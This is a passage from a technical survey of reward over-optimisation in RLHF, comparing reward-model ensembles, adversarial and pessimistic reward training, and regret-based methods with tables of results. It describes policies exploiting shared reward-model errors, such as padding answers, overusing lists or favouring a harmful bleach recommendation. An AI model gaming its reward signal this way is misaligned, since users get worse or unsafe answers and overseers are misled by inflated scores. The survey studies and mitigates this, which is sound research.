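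The choice of rule mattered less than the diversity of the models. These are the best-of-n win rates in per cent for ensembles with different pretraining runs, according to a larger reward model:

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
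| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 79.2 |

The mean did better in every row except the first, where the reward models were smallest and least accurate. In reinforcement learning, the differences between rules were also small for the largest models. With the weakest KL penalty on the summaries, the judge's average reward was 2.37 for the mean and 2.40 for the mean minus one standard deviation, compared with 1.73 for a single model.

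Even diverse ensembles still needed the KL penalty. With the smallest reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the judge's reward for summaries from −0.34 to −0.82 when the ensemble's rewards were averaged. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, so it probably shared some of the ensemble's errors. A separate language model not trained on those comparisons detected more over-optimisation.

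### Errors that every model shares

The five reward models in an ensemble can all be wrong in the same way. After training against the ensemble, about half of the dialogue answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became very short and left out numbers. All the reward models in each ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so the scores did not reveal the problem.

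*Helping or Herding?* offers an explanation based on earlier work on ensembles. Models tend to disagree about examples near the boundary between good and bad answers, but they may all extrapolate in the same direction far from the training data, which is where policy training moves the answers. For instance, annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths the annotators never saw.

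The spread of an ensemble's scores does not reflect errors that all its models share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation $s$ and an independent part with standard deviation $t$. The error of the average of $K$ models then has standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+t^2/K}$, but the scores differ from each other only by about $t$. With $s=1$, $t=0.5$ and five models, the average is typically wrong by 1.02, but the spread is only about 0.5. A thousand models would lower the error to 1.00 and leave the spread the same.

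*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for policies. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, its policy converges to the policy for the true reward. If the models share a bias, it converges instead to the policy for the biased average. Pessimism helps only if at least some of the models give the bad answer a low score, as two of the ten did in the example.

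### Penalising the whole policy

The minimum and variance rules penalise each answer separately. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use last-layer uncertainty to penalise the policy as a whole. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the worst weight vector within a distance $b$ of the estimate:

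$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M\le b}\;\mathbb E_\pi[r_\phi]-\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[r_\phi]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over reference answers, such as good human-written ones. The matrix $M$ is the sum of $e\,e^\top$ over all answers in the comparison data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The minimum has the same form as in the linear method of Zhu and colleagues. It equals the policy's estimated advantage minus $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$, where $g$ is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the reference answers.

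Uncertainties can cancel in this average. Suppose the policy gives two answers equally often, and their features differ from the reference by +2 and −2 in one poorly covered direction. An error in the weight for that direction would raise one answer's reward and lower the other's by the same amount, so the policy's average reward would not change, and $g=0$. A penalty on each answer would still lower both rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is never more pessimistic than a penalty on each answer.

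Their error bound assumes an infinitely wide network, an idealisation in which training behaves much like regression on fixed features. $M$ can also overstate coverage, because it uses the features of each answer separately, whereas Zhu and colleagues build their matrix from the feature differences within each comparison. If the two answers in each comparison always have the same value in some direction, the comparisons contain no information about that direction, but $M$ still counts it as well covered. Subtracting the reference answers removes this error only where the policy's answers and the reference answers also share that value.

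In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the last-layer uncertainty rose as the estimated reward moved away from the gold reward. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, with roughly the same total size as the single 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave a weaker signal, especially on summaries. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on human preferences and compared their answers, using GPT-4 together with human labellers. PPO in the table is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm with a KL penalty. The rest of each percentage is ties:

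| AdvPO against | Dialogue: wins–losses | Summaries: wins–losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| Last-layer penalty on each answer | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter models, penalty on each answer | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
| Five low-cost adapters on one model, penalty on each answer | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

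AdvPO won every comparison, but much of its advantage on summaries came from using reference answers. Its lead over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO used them too. In PPO, using reference answers only subtracts a constant from the reward for each prompt, which cannot change the optimal policy, so PPO's gain from them must come from the training process. In AdvPO, the reference answers also enter the penalty, which changes the optimal policy.

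The ensemble of three small models seems to have done no better than PPO with a single larger reward model, since AdvPO beat both by about the same margin. For a fixed amount of memory, a larger reward model may therefore be a better choice than an ensemble. In direct comparisons, the last-layer penalty on each answer beat PPO by 50 to 30 on summaries and 33.5 to 27 on dialogue.

### Cheaper ensembles and offline training

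Yan and colleagues' five-headed reward model is an ensemble that takes little compute, because the heads share one network. Each head predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and each training example goes to one head at random. Two mixtures of the lowest score and the most confident head's score led by 1.0% and 1.4% after 200 training steps, and by about 2% after 800.

Training on the lowest of the five scores, the pessimistic choice, beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Training on the highest score brought faster progress on some tasks at first, then a decline. Results from training on the average fell between these two and also tended to decline late in training. A mixture with 60% of the weight on the confident head beat the average on most benchmarks where training had a clear effect. However, the five heads share nearly all of their network, so they probably share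 most of their errors, and their average may be little better than a single score.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses reward models in offline training to stop DPO from pushing the implied reward gap to infinity when a pair has only one label. The method uses a squared-error regression, like that of Sahu and Wells, to fit the policy's change in log-odds from the reference policy to a trained reward model's finite reward gap divided by β. The pairs of answers used in this regression need no labels. If the reward gap is 1 and β = 0.1, the target change in log-odds is 10. With enough varied pairs, the minimiser is the plug-in policy for $\hat r$, so this version is the standard pipeline without reinforcement learning.

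The pessimistic version takes a family of reward models and maximises the policy's worst-case improvement across the family. Fisch and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding another KL term to the distillation loss. Their methods performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, especially the pessimistic version. This version can protect against a bias only if the family includes a reward model without it, so developers need some idea of what the bias might be.

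### Is an information-bottleneck penalty a form of pessimism?

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to prevent shared errors by changing what the reward model learns. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and answer into a short vector $h$ of 128 or 256 numbers. The training loss rewards correct predictions of people's choices and penalises any other information in the vector. Answers that GPT-4 judged repetitive, overcautious or off-topic turned out to lie far from the starting model's answers in this compressed space. During policy training, a second penalty therefore lowers the reward by γ times the distance

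$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of $h$ over the starting model's answers.

Miao and colleagues describe this penalty as theoretically equivalent to pessimism. Their argument begins with a reward that is linear in fixed features and the ellipsoid that Zhu and colleagues use. It then needs several more steps:

- The answers in the comparison data are independent draws from the starting model, and their features average to zero. The matrix of feature differences is then about twice the starting model's covariance matrix.
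- The minimum over reward functions moves inside the average over answers, so each answer gets its own worst reward function.
- A reference vector, the starting model's average features, enters the penalty.

The first assumption does not match their experiments. The comparisons came from Anthropic's dialogue datasets, where other language models wrote the answers. The starting models were Llama, Mistral and Qwen models fine-tuned on different conversations. Two answers to the same prompt are also rarely independent, because both reflect the prompt. Features that describe only the prompt vary a lot across the data but cancel in every comparison.

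Moving the minimum inside the average also changes the problem and generally gives a lower value, for the same reason that Zhang and colleagues' method is less pessimistic than a penalty on each answer. The result is still a reasonable penalty for unusual answers, but it equals the pessimistic objective only in a special case. With γ fixed, the penalty also stays the same size no matter how many comparisons the reward model is trained on.

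Adding the penalty to InfoRM helped most on harmlessness prompts. With Llama 2, the version with the penalty won 39% of comparisons against the version without it on these prompts and lost 16%. On helpfulness prompts, it won 28% and lost 24%.

### When the average does as well

Miao and colleagues also tested the three ensemble rules on four newer language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared answers from a policy trained with InfoRM, without the distance penalty, to answers from policies trained with each alternative. The table shows InfoRM's wins minus its losses in percentage points, first for helpfulness prompts and then for harmlessness prompts. A lower number means a stronger alternative:

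| Alternative | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward model, no KL penalty | 45 / 56 | 20 / 63 | 67 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 55 / 7 | 51 / −2 | 61 / 5 | 47 / −8 |
| Ensemble, mean | 34 / 43 | 16 / 41 | 20 / 18 | 13 / 30 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 26 / 33 | 15 / 37 | 40 / 37 | 29 / 36 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 33 / 41 | 17 / 42 | 30 / 31 | 25 / 37 |

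Every ensemble did better than a single reward model without a KL penalty. Of the three rules, the mean clearly did best for Mistral and Qwen2.5, the minimum did best for Llama 2, and the rules differed little on helpfulness for Llama 3. These rankings are indirect because the ensembles were never compared head-to-head.

The average often matched or beat the pessimistic rules when the reward models were reasonably accurate and their labels were not deliberately corrupted. Pessimism's advantage was clearest in Coste and colleagues' runs with 25% wrong labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) nevertheless keeps only the minimum and variance rules, on the grounds that they have proved more effective. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike, because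 the minimum uses only the lowest score.

The standard pipeline, a single reward model with a KL penalty, beat all three ensembles on harmlessness prompts for all four language models, but lost to all three on helpfulness prompts. Miao and colleagues list no KL penalty for the ensembles, so these results don't show what an ensemble adds to a well-tuned standard pipeline. Coste and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the KL coefficient for each rule. With noisy labels, the minimum and variance rules matched or beat a single reward model at every coefficient, and their lead was largest when the coefficient was small.

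## What changes when the reward is trained adversarially, or regret replaces value?

An ensemble lowers an answer's reward only if its members disagree about that answer. Developers can instead train a single reward model to give low scores to the answers that a policy favours, as far as the comparisons allow. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) call their version pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) and argue that it makes the KL penalty unnecessary.

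### Training the reward model against sampled answers

PET starts from an ordinary maximum-likelihood reward model and then solves

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\alpha\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]\big)+\mathcal L(r),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss on the comparisons. This is the objective behind RPO, except that it has no KL term and the reward moves first.

The maximum covers only best-of-n policies that share a fixed starting model but may use any reward model to pick the answer. (Xu and colleagues' name for best-of-n is rejection sampling.) If the aim is a high score under $r$, nothing picks better from a given set of answers than $r$ itself. The best policy for any $r$ is therefore best-of-n with $r$, and no policy training is needed during the game. Each round has three steps:

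1. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 answers from the starting model and keep the one with the highest current score.
2. Draw an answer from the baseline policy, which is the same model with less randomness.
3. Take a gradient step on $r$ that lowers the score of the first answer relative to the second and keeps the loss on a batch of comparisons low.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with a billion parameters and α = 0.1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each summary with one written by a person. These are the win rates for best-of-n:

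| n | PET reward | Ordinary reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 38.2% | 28.4% |
| 32 | 36.6% | 32.0% |
| 64 | 39.2% | 32.0% |
| 128 | 36.8% | 34.2% |

PET is ahead in every row, though its lead is smallest at n = 128. The ordinary reward's win rate never falls as n grows, so there is no over-optimisation here, and PET's gain must come at least partly from something other than preventing a decline.

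The test of the claim about KL used PPO:

| Reward | With KL penalty: win rate | KL from reference | Without KL penalty: win rate | KL from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |

Without a penalty, optimizing the ordinary reward produces a terrible policy, while optimizing the PET reward produces a good one, although it is very far from the reference policy. This is strong evidence that PET usefully changed the reward model, but weak evidence for replacing the standard pipeline, which reached 40.2% against PET's 40.8%. Combining PET with the penalty did worse than using either alone.

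PET with PPO won between 50.1% and 72.0% of direct comparisons against six alternatives, including DPO, RPO and χPO. On film reviews, where the goal was positive sentiment, it scored 98.3, and the next best method, DPO, scored 95.0. The training set was a quarter of the usual size.

### What takes over from the KL penalty

Xu and colleagues argue that the game already makes the reward pessimistic, so a KL penalty only excludes good policies that are far from the reference. *Sail into the Headwind* supports part of this argument by showing that a small divergence from the initial model doesn't provide enough pessimism by itself. Xu and colleagues prove RPO's bound without its KL part, which came to 0.8 in the earlier example of a 200-token answer.

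However, the bound covers only best-of-n policies, whose KL divergence from the starting model is automatically limited. An answer's chance of appearing among 64 draws is at most 64 times its probability in a single draw, so best-of-64 never gives an answer more than 64 times as often as the starting model does, and its KL divergence is at most log 64, or about 4.2. The PPO policy, with a divergence of 114 from the reference, has no such guarantee.

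PET also directly lowers the scores of only the answers it samples. A one-in-a-million answer will be sampled for about one prompt in 16,000. PPO may later find such answers, and they will score low only if the reward model has generalised from the sampled ones. On the Reddit summaries, it evidently generalised well enough.

The KL term also determined how often the policy gives each of two answers with equal reward. In the rug example, suppose the starting model and the baseline are both the reference policy, which gives the bleach answer C 2% of the time. With n = 64 and α = 0.01, PET lowers the reward of C from 1.39 to 0.98 and the reward of the good answer A from 1.00 to 0.98, so the two are exactly tied. The policy that solves the game gives C about 6% of the time, but the reward model doesn't specify that mixture. If training leaves C's score slightly above A's, best-of-64 recommends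 bleach 73% of the time, and if it leaves C's score slightly below, almost never. With a KL penalty, the tied answers would keep their reference odds, and the policy would give C about 4% of the time.

The bound also assumes that the reward class is bounded and contains the true reward, but not that the class is convex. Without convexity, choosing the reward first can fail, as with RPO. Suppose the data fix the reward of answer A at 0.5 and leave two candidate reward functions. The first gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, and the second gives B 0 and C 0.99. PET selects the second because its highest reward is slightly lower, and best-of-n then returns C. If the first candidate is true, C has a reward of 0, and more comparisons of the same kind will not help. The bound should rule this out whenever some other function in the class ranks A first. A suitable mixture of the two candidates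 would rank A first and solve the problem, but a neural reward class may not contain it.

The starting model, the number of draws and the loss on the comparisons replace the KL penalty during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, only generalisation protects the policy. The method requires sampling 64 answers per prompt at every step and choosing a new coefficient, α.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes best-of-n pessimistic without an adversarial game. It builds on random network distillation, which trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and treats a large imitation error as a sign of unfamiliar input. The paper proves an improvement over ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting that is not meant as a realistic model of language or rewards.

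### Pessimism when preferences can be circular

When preferences are circular, there is no reward function to be pessimistic about. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, work with a preference function $p(y,y')$ instead, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. Leaving out KL terms, the natural pessimistic objective is

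$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\;p(\pi,\pi'),$$

where $\mathcal P$ contains every preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. The policy has to do well against any opponent $\pi'$ under the least favourable preferences.

This objective can have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose answer 1 always beats answer 2, and answer 3 never appears in the data. A policy that always gives answer 1 has a worst-case win rate of zero, because the opponent can give answer 3 and the adversary can assume that answer 3 always wins. The highest worst-case win rate is 25%, which a policy reaches by giving answers 1 and 3 half the time each. If answer 1 in fact always beats answer 3, then always giving answer 1 would beat this mixed policy 75% of the time. Pessimism about rewards gives an unknown answer a low score, but when the objective uses preferences, the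 opponent can give the unknown answer too, so the policy hedges by giving it some of the time.

Gupta and colleagues solve this by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover. In the example, always giving answer 1 is then optimal. In general, they prove that the resulting policy beats every covered policy with a probability of at least

$$\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how far a covered policy may be from the data and ε limits how much the functions in $\mathcal P$ disagree on the data. In simulations with three answers, the restricted version was a safe default when the rarely sampled answer was bad. When that answer was actually good, ignoring uncertainty sometimes worked better.

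The practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy to beat a moving average of its earlier versions. At the same time, it trains the preference model to make the policy lose, with a penalty for departing from the maximum-likelihood model on the data. A variant called PRPO uses a reward model instead of a preference model. P3O maximises an upper bound on the worst-case objective, so a high value doesn't guarantee a good worst case. It can also mix answers from the data into the opponent, but the language-model experiments set the weight on those answers to zero because the reference policy was already close to the data. The experiments therefore test the adversarial preference model more than they test the restriction on opponents.

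The experiments used a 770-million-parameter policy for Reddit summaries and an 8-billion-parameter one for helpful dialogue, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. P3O and PRPO used a KL coefficient of 0.00001. The baselines were DPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE, and Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. Each baseline's KL coefficient was tuned separately over a wide range. On summaries, P3O and PRPO had higher win rates than all three baselines, and their win rates did not decline with further training, while DPO got much worse.

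In dialogue, the judge rated Nash-EMA about as highly, but both Nash-EMA and REINFORCE wrote answers 40% to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly every answer as a list, and Nash-EMA did so for more than half. When Gupta and colleagues asked the judge to favor answers that were helpful but not too wordy, P3O and PRPO won clearly.

Adversarial training can correct errors that all the reward models in an ensemble share, such as overrating lists. If the policy starts to produce lists, training lowers the score for lists until the reward model fits the comparison data less well.

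The result for summaries is less clear because the judge's instructions described a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries". This favoured P3O and PRPO, which wrote shorter summaries than the baselines. The method also replaces one sensitive setting with another, since the weight on the preference model's penalty needed tuning, over seven values for summaries.

### From worst-case value to worst-case regret

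*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) points out that pessimism reduces overestimation but adds underestimation. Suppose answer A is worth exactly 0.5 and answer B is worth between 0.2 and 1.0. The worst-case rule picks A because B could be worth only 0.2. But A could turn out to be 0.5 worse than B, while B can be at most 0.3 worse than A.

Regret measures these losses. The regret of a policy under a reward function is the shortfall from the best policy under that same function, and the robust version chooses

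$$\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\max_{\pi'}\mathbb E_{\pi'}[r]-\mathbb E_\pi[r]\Big\}.$$

In the example, minimizing worst-case regret picks B, which has a worst-case regret of 0.3. Regret also suits comparison data because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the regret. It needs no fixed baseline policy because the baseline is the best policy under each reward function.

With two answers, this rule is the plug-in rule in disguise. Let their rewards lie independently in $[l_1,u_1]$ and $[l_2,u_2]$, with neither certain to be better. Choosing the first risks a regret of $u_2-l_1$, and choosing the second risks $u_1-l_2$. The first choice is better when

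$$u_2-l_1<u_1-l_2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{l_1+u_1}{2}>\frac{l_2+u_2}{2},$$

so the rule picks the higher midpoint. If one answer is certain to be better, it has the higher midpoint too. When each interval is an estimate plus or minus an error, the midpoint is the estimate, and the size of the error has no effect on the choice.

Randomising lowers the worst-case regret. If the policy gives B with probability $p$, its regret is $0.5(1-p)$ when B is worth 1.0 and $0.3p$ when B is worth 0.2. The two are equal at $p=0.625$, where the regret is about 0.19.

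The midpoint rule can fail when there are more than two answers. Suppose a third answer, C, is worth between 0.1 and 1.0, and randomising isn't allowed. Choosing B now risks a regret of 0.8, because B could be worth 0.2 while C is worth 1.0. Choosing A still risks only 0.5, so the regret rule switches from B to A, even though C has the largest possible regret of the three. With many uncertain answers, as in language models, a regret rule can therefore be as cautious as a worst-case rule, and its choice depends on which other answers are possible.

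Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, illustrate the drawback of optimizing for the worst case with a newspaper seller. Papers cost 0.1 and sell for 2, and demand is about 100 with a standard deviation of 10. An unsold paper loses much less money than a missed sale, so the best order based on past data is about 117. Protecting against the worst nearby demand distribution lowers it to about 112. The larger order earns more for most of the normal distributions in the uncertainty set, and where it earns less, the difference is much smaller than its gains elsewhere.

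### The exact solution for one prompt

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply this idea to learned rewards. They start from a Wasserstein ball of distributions over reward functions. Expected reward depends only on the average reward function, so for each prompt the ball reduces to all reward vectors $s$ with

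$$\sum_i|s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta .$$

The adversary has a total budget δ to spread over all possible answers. If each answer's reward can instead be off by up to δ independently, the resulting policy is the same as with a total budget of 2δ.

For a given policy, the worst-case regret is

$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i .$$

The adversary can use its whole budget to raise the reward of one answer that has a high estimated reward and a low probability. So the policy protects against missing a good answer, whereas the pessimistic methods protect against choosing an overestimated one.

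Without a KL term, the best policy gives the most probability to the answer with the highest estimated reward. Every other answer gets probability $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$ if its estimated reward $\hat r_i$ is above a threshold $t$, and zero otherwise. The top answer gets the rest. As $\delta$ grows, the threshold falls and more answers receive some probability. If $\delta$ is smaller than the gap between the top two estimated rewards, the top answer gets all the probability, as it does under the plug-in policy.

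For the rug, where the estimates are 1.39 for C, 1.00 for A and 0 for B, the solutions are:

| δ | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

However large the budget δ, the policy gives the bleach answer at least one third of the time, because it never gives a lower-ranked answer more often than a higher-ranked one. As δ grows, the policy approaches equal probabilities for all the answers. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) describes the same shift towards the centre of the available choices in other linear problems. A language model that gave every possible answer equal probability would produce almost nothing but random text.

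Wang and colleagues prove that if the estimated and true rewards rank the answers in the same order, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as that of the worst-case policy with the same uncertainty set. But under that condition the plug-in policy without a KL term is better than both, because its top answer is the best one. In the rug example, the estimates rank the answers in the wrong order. There, the worst-case policy at δ = 1 gives A and C equally often and does better than the regret policy, which gives C 69% of the time.

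Regret also loses the main theoretical advantage of pessimism, which is that the bound for worst-case value depends on how well the data cover the best policy. The bound for regret depends on the largest difference, relative to the data, between the best policy and any policy that could be optimal under some reward in the set. This difference can be the smaller quantity when the plausible policies resemble each other, because the parts they share cancel out. But if "always recommend bleach" is one of those policies, the coverage constant in the rug example rises from about 2 to about 400.

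### A bonus in place of a penalty

Nobody can list every answer to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues replace the maximum in the formula with a smooth version. An answer's reward then becomes $\hat r_i+\delta\sigma_i$, where

$$\sigma_i\propto\exp\!\big((\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau\big)$$

and the temperature τ controls how widely the bonus spreads. Answers with high scores and low probabilities get the most. In training, the method samples 16 answers per prompt, estimates the bonuses from their scores and probabilities, and passes the new rewards to GRPO. The extra computation is negligible.

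However, the estimate is fragile. Under the published formula, with a budget of 40 and equal scores, 16 equally likely answers each get a bonus of 2.5, and these equal bonuses cancel within the group. If one answer is a million times less likely than the others, every bonus falls below 0.0001. A 100-token answer is a million times less likely than another if its tokens are on average 13% less likely. The bonus should therefore matter only in groups whose answers have similar probabilities.

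The experiments used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. A small reward model provided the training signal, and a larger one, which the policy never trained on, provided the evaluation. The table shows the highest evaluation score in each run, averaged over five seeds, as an improvement over the starting model:

| Method | Peak evaluation reward | Training reward at the peak | KL at the peak |
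| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The best regret method beats GRPO by 0.16 and the worst-case value method by 0.64. The version closest to the exact solution, which gives one answer the whole bonus, does slightly worse than GRPO. The gain therefore depends on smoothing the bonus across answers and on a budget that grows in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The training loss has no KL term, but KL still determines how cautious the method is through this budget.

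None of the methods in the table used a KL penalty, so the standard pipeline is missing from the comparison. Wang and colleagues also used the evaluation model's scores to choose the regret method's settings from a grid of more than 30 combinations. The five ensemble members were small models of different types, which may explain why averaging them did worse than using the single reward model.

The results depended heavily on the quality of the training reward. In the main test, the training reward agreed with the evaluation model on 85.7% of pairs. With a reward model that agreed on 95.2%, all the methods gave similar results, and the regret method had little to correct.

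### When regret leads back to the plug-in policy

Fiechtner and Blanchet identify conditions under which worst-case regret gives the same decision as empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing whatever has the lowest average loss on the data. If the loss is a strictly convex quadratic and the uncertainty set is a type-2 Wasserstein ball, the two decisions are identical for a ball of any size. Estimating an average shows why. With the loss $(\theta-x)^2$, the regret of an estimate θ is its squared distance from the true mean $m$. If $m$ can be anywhere within ρ of the sample mean $\bar x$, then

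$$\max_{|m-\bar x|\le\rho}(\theta-m)^2=\big(|\theta-\bar x|+\rho\big)^2,$$

which is smallest at $\theta=\bar x$, whatever ρ is.

The match is approximate for other losses. If the loss is smooth in the data and strictly convex in the decision, empirical risk minimisation is optimal for worst-case regret up to first-order terms in the radius. This result doesn't apply to the newspaper seller's loss, which has a kink where supply equals demand. Even computing the worst-case regret is NP-hard for general losses with such kinks.

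Expected reward without a KL term is linear in the policy, so it isn't strictly convex either. Adding the KL term makes the problem strictly convex, and the regret version then stays close to the standard pipeline. By Kang's formula, the regret of a policy in regularised value is β times its KL divergence from the best policy. Take two answers whose reward gap lies between $g-e$ and $g+e$. Setting the regrets at the two ends equal gives

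$$\pi=\frac{1}{2e}\int_{g-e}^{g+e}\hat\pi_u\,du,$$

where $\hat\pi_u$ is the plug-in policy for a gap of $u$. The regret policy is the average of the plug-in policies over the interval. With equal reference probabilities, β = 0.5 and an estimated gap of 0.5, the better answer gets these probabilities:

| Possible error in the gap | Plug-in | Worst-case regret | Worst-case advantage over the reference |
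| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

For moderate errors, a developer who switches to worst-case regret and keeps the KL penalty gets almost exactly the standard policy.

Larger errors have more effect, but they don't make the regret policy avoid the uncertain answer. In the rug example at β = 0.1, if the reward of C can vary by one standard error in either direction and the estimate for A is fixed, the plug-in policy recommends bleach 66% of the time and the regret policy 53%. Subtracting the same standard error from C's reward instead brings the rate close to zero.
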